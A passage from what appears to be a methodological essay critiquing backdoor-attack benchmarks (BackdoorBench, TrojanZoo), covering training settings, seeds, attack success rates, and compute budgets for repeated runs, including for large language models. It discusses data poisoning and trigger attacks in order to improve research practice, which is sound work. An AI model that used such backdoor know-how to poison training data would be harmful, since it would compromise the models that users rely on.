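The papers also leave it unclear whether the recipe includes augmentation. In the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues say they used only basic training, without tricks such as augmentation. But their clean PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.9% on CIFAR-10, while Schwarzschild and colleagues got only 87.1% without augmentation from ResNet-18, a close relative. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues suggest that networks learned the patch trigger slowly because it was too small to withstand augmentation. At least some of the experiments therefore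 probably used flips and crops.

A common recipe can also suit some networks much better than others. Under BackdoorBench's recipe, several attacks, including the patch attack and WaNet, failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. But Wu and colleagues report that this network reached a clean accuracy of only 64.7% on CIFAR-10, so it had learned the main task too poorly to be worth deploying. The failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a well-trained EfficientNet-B3 would resist backdoors.

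The same applies to attacks. Abad and colleagues tested five attacks in a common setup without defences. The blended-picture attack had an average ASR of 51% on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 and 99% on a vision transformer. The AdvDoor attack averaged over 95% on every CIFAR-100 network and almost zero on every ImageNet network. A ranking of attacks from one of these combinations of dataset and network wouldn't carry over to the others.

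When an original paper didn't give a setting, Wu and colleagues searched for a value that produced results similar to the published ones, then kept it for all other experiments. This is a sensible way to check that an implementation works, but it also allows a result obtained with favourable settings to influence the benchmark. If the victim would choose the missing setting, the search may recover the original paper's choice when an independent test should use a different one.

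They chose not to tune each method separately, partly because it would take too many resources and partly because a user wouldn't know how to find the best values in practice. They also consider sensitivity to settings a measure of a method's quality. That is a good argument for fixed settings, but measuring sensitivity requires varying them. The 2024 version varies the trigger for several attacks, for example its size or visibility, but not the victim's learning rate, weight decay or training length.

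All 8,000 evaluations in the first version used seed 0, which makes them reproducible but doesn't show how typical they are. Wu and colleagues repeated one set of experiments, on the effect of the poison rate, with five seeds. The results varied little in most cases but widely for two defences. One of these, Neural Cleanse, removes a backdoor only if it first detects one. Over five runs with the same attack, it detected the backdoor in some runs and missed it in others, so the ASR was either low or high, and the published result for seed 0 shows only one of those outcomes.

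The benchmark probably also understates how unstable attacks are in general, because Wu and colleagues excluded methods that had too many settings or whose results varied even when the settings stayed the same. These exclusions are a reasonable way to keep a codebase manageable, but they remove some of the attacks for which repeated runs matter most.

In *TROJANZOO*, which describes another platform, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) mainly consider a different threat model, in which an attacker trains a model and offers it for reuse. They trained ten models for each attack and setting, more than most papers do, but they report only the averages.

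In one study, the attacker's control over training made a large difference to the results. The study compared two ways of using altered images that made up 1% of the training mixture. One adds them to the training set and shuffles it, as happens when an attacker supplies data. The other puts some into every batch, which requires control of the training code. The second method raised the ASR from 59.3% to 72.4% for the patch attack, and from 46.2% to 79.2% for an attack that uses reflections as triggers. The lower numbers are the relevant ones for a reader worried about poisoned data.

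Fine-tuning by the victim can change how attacks rank. Before any fine-tuning, TrojanNN, an attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons, had an ASR of 91.5%, compared with 79.2% for the reflection attack and 72.4% for the patch attack. After the victim fine-tuned the whole network, the patch attack had the highest ASR at 30.4%, followed by TrojanNN at 27.1% and the reflection attack at 12.4%. The reflection attack clearly lost its lead over the patch attack, but the gap between the patch attack and TrojanNN is small, and readers can't tell whether it is more than chance without the individual results.

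Naming the benchmark a paper used doesn't tell readers its training settings. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) used BackdoorBench to train its backdoored models, but with batches of 256 images instead of 128, 200 epochs instead of 100, and a learning rate of 0.001. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) also builds on BackdoorBench, but takes the settings for rival attacks from their original papers or code. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), which isn't presented as a benchmark, trains on CIFAR-10 for 182 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1. Learning rates in respectable papers can thus differ by a factor of 100 for the same dataset.

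A benchmark recipe is still a good default for the "standard recipe" column if its clean accuracy is close to what the network can normally reach. The paper should name the benchmark's version and list every setting the authors changed.

### When repeated runs cost too much

For small image models, computing time is rarely a convincing reason to skip these runs. The 2,798 successful experiments of Abad and colleagues took a little over 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, including the defences. At that rate, twelve runs take less than a day.

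The total computing time is harder to dismiss. Their study used up the annual computing credits of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, but the reported experiments used only about 78% of those credits. Errors and preparation took much of the rest. They propose a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't have to rerun the same methods for each new paper. That would free computing time for repeated runs of the new method, as long as the list includes each baseline's spread as well as its average.

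The objection is strongest for large language models, where one run can use a project's whole budget. A minimum version for such models could combine two full-scale runs with 15 small ones. The second full-scale run would use half as many altered examples and a new seed, to check that the first result isn't close to the transition zone. The small runs would use models from the same family and cover five poison counts with three seeds each. If a full-scale run takes 1,000 GPU-hours and a small one takes 20, the total is 2 × 1,000 + 15 × 20 = 2,300 GPU-hours, only 15% more than the two large runs alone.

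The small runs can show how much seeds matter and which settings deserve attention, but not how many altered examples are needed to backdoor the large model, because the transition zone can move with model size, as it did in Lelle's experiments.

Some further checks need little or no extra training. The authors can measure the ASR at saved checkpoints to see whether it was still changing when training stopped. They can also resume training from a late checkpoint with a new data order, which tests part of the effect of the seed with a fraction of the compute of a full run. Finally, they can plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and poison set. The triggers might interfere with each other, and they all share one seed, but the results would give a first idea of how much the ASR varies between backdoors.

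If only one full-scale run is possible, the paper should describe it as one run, with wording such as "one model had an ASR of 97%" rather than "the attack achieves an ASR of 97%". The second wording suggests that the next model would behave the same way, which a single run can't establish. A single run can still be enough to prove that a vulnerability exists.

An attacker who publishes a large model pays for every training attempt, as researchers do, so reporting a single success with an honest count of attempts describes that threat fairly well. When the attacker only supplies data, the victim pays for the training, so the attack costs the attacker little even if the model is enormous. For these attacks, the small-model runs and the second full-scale run are the last experiments to cut.
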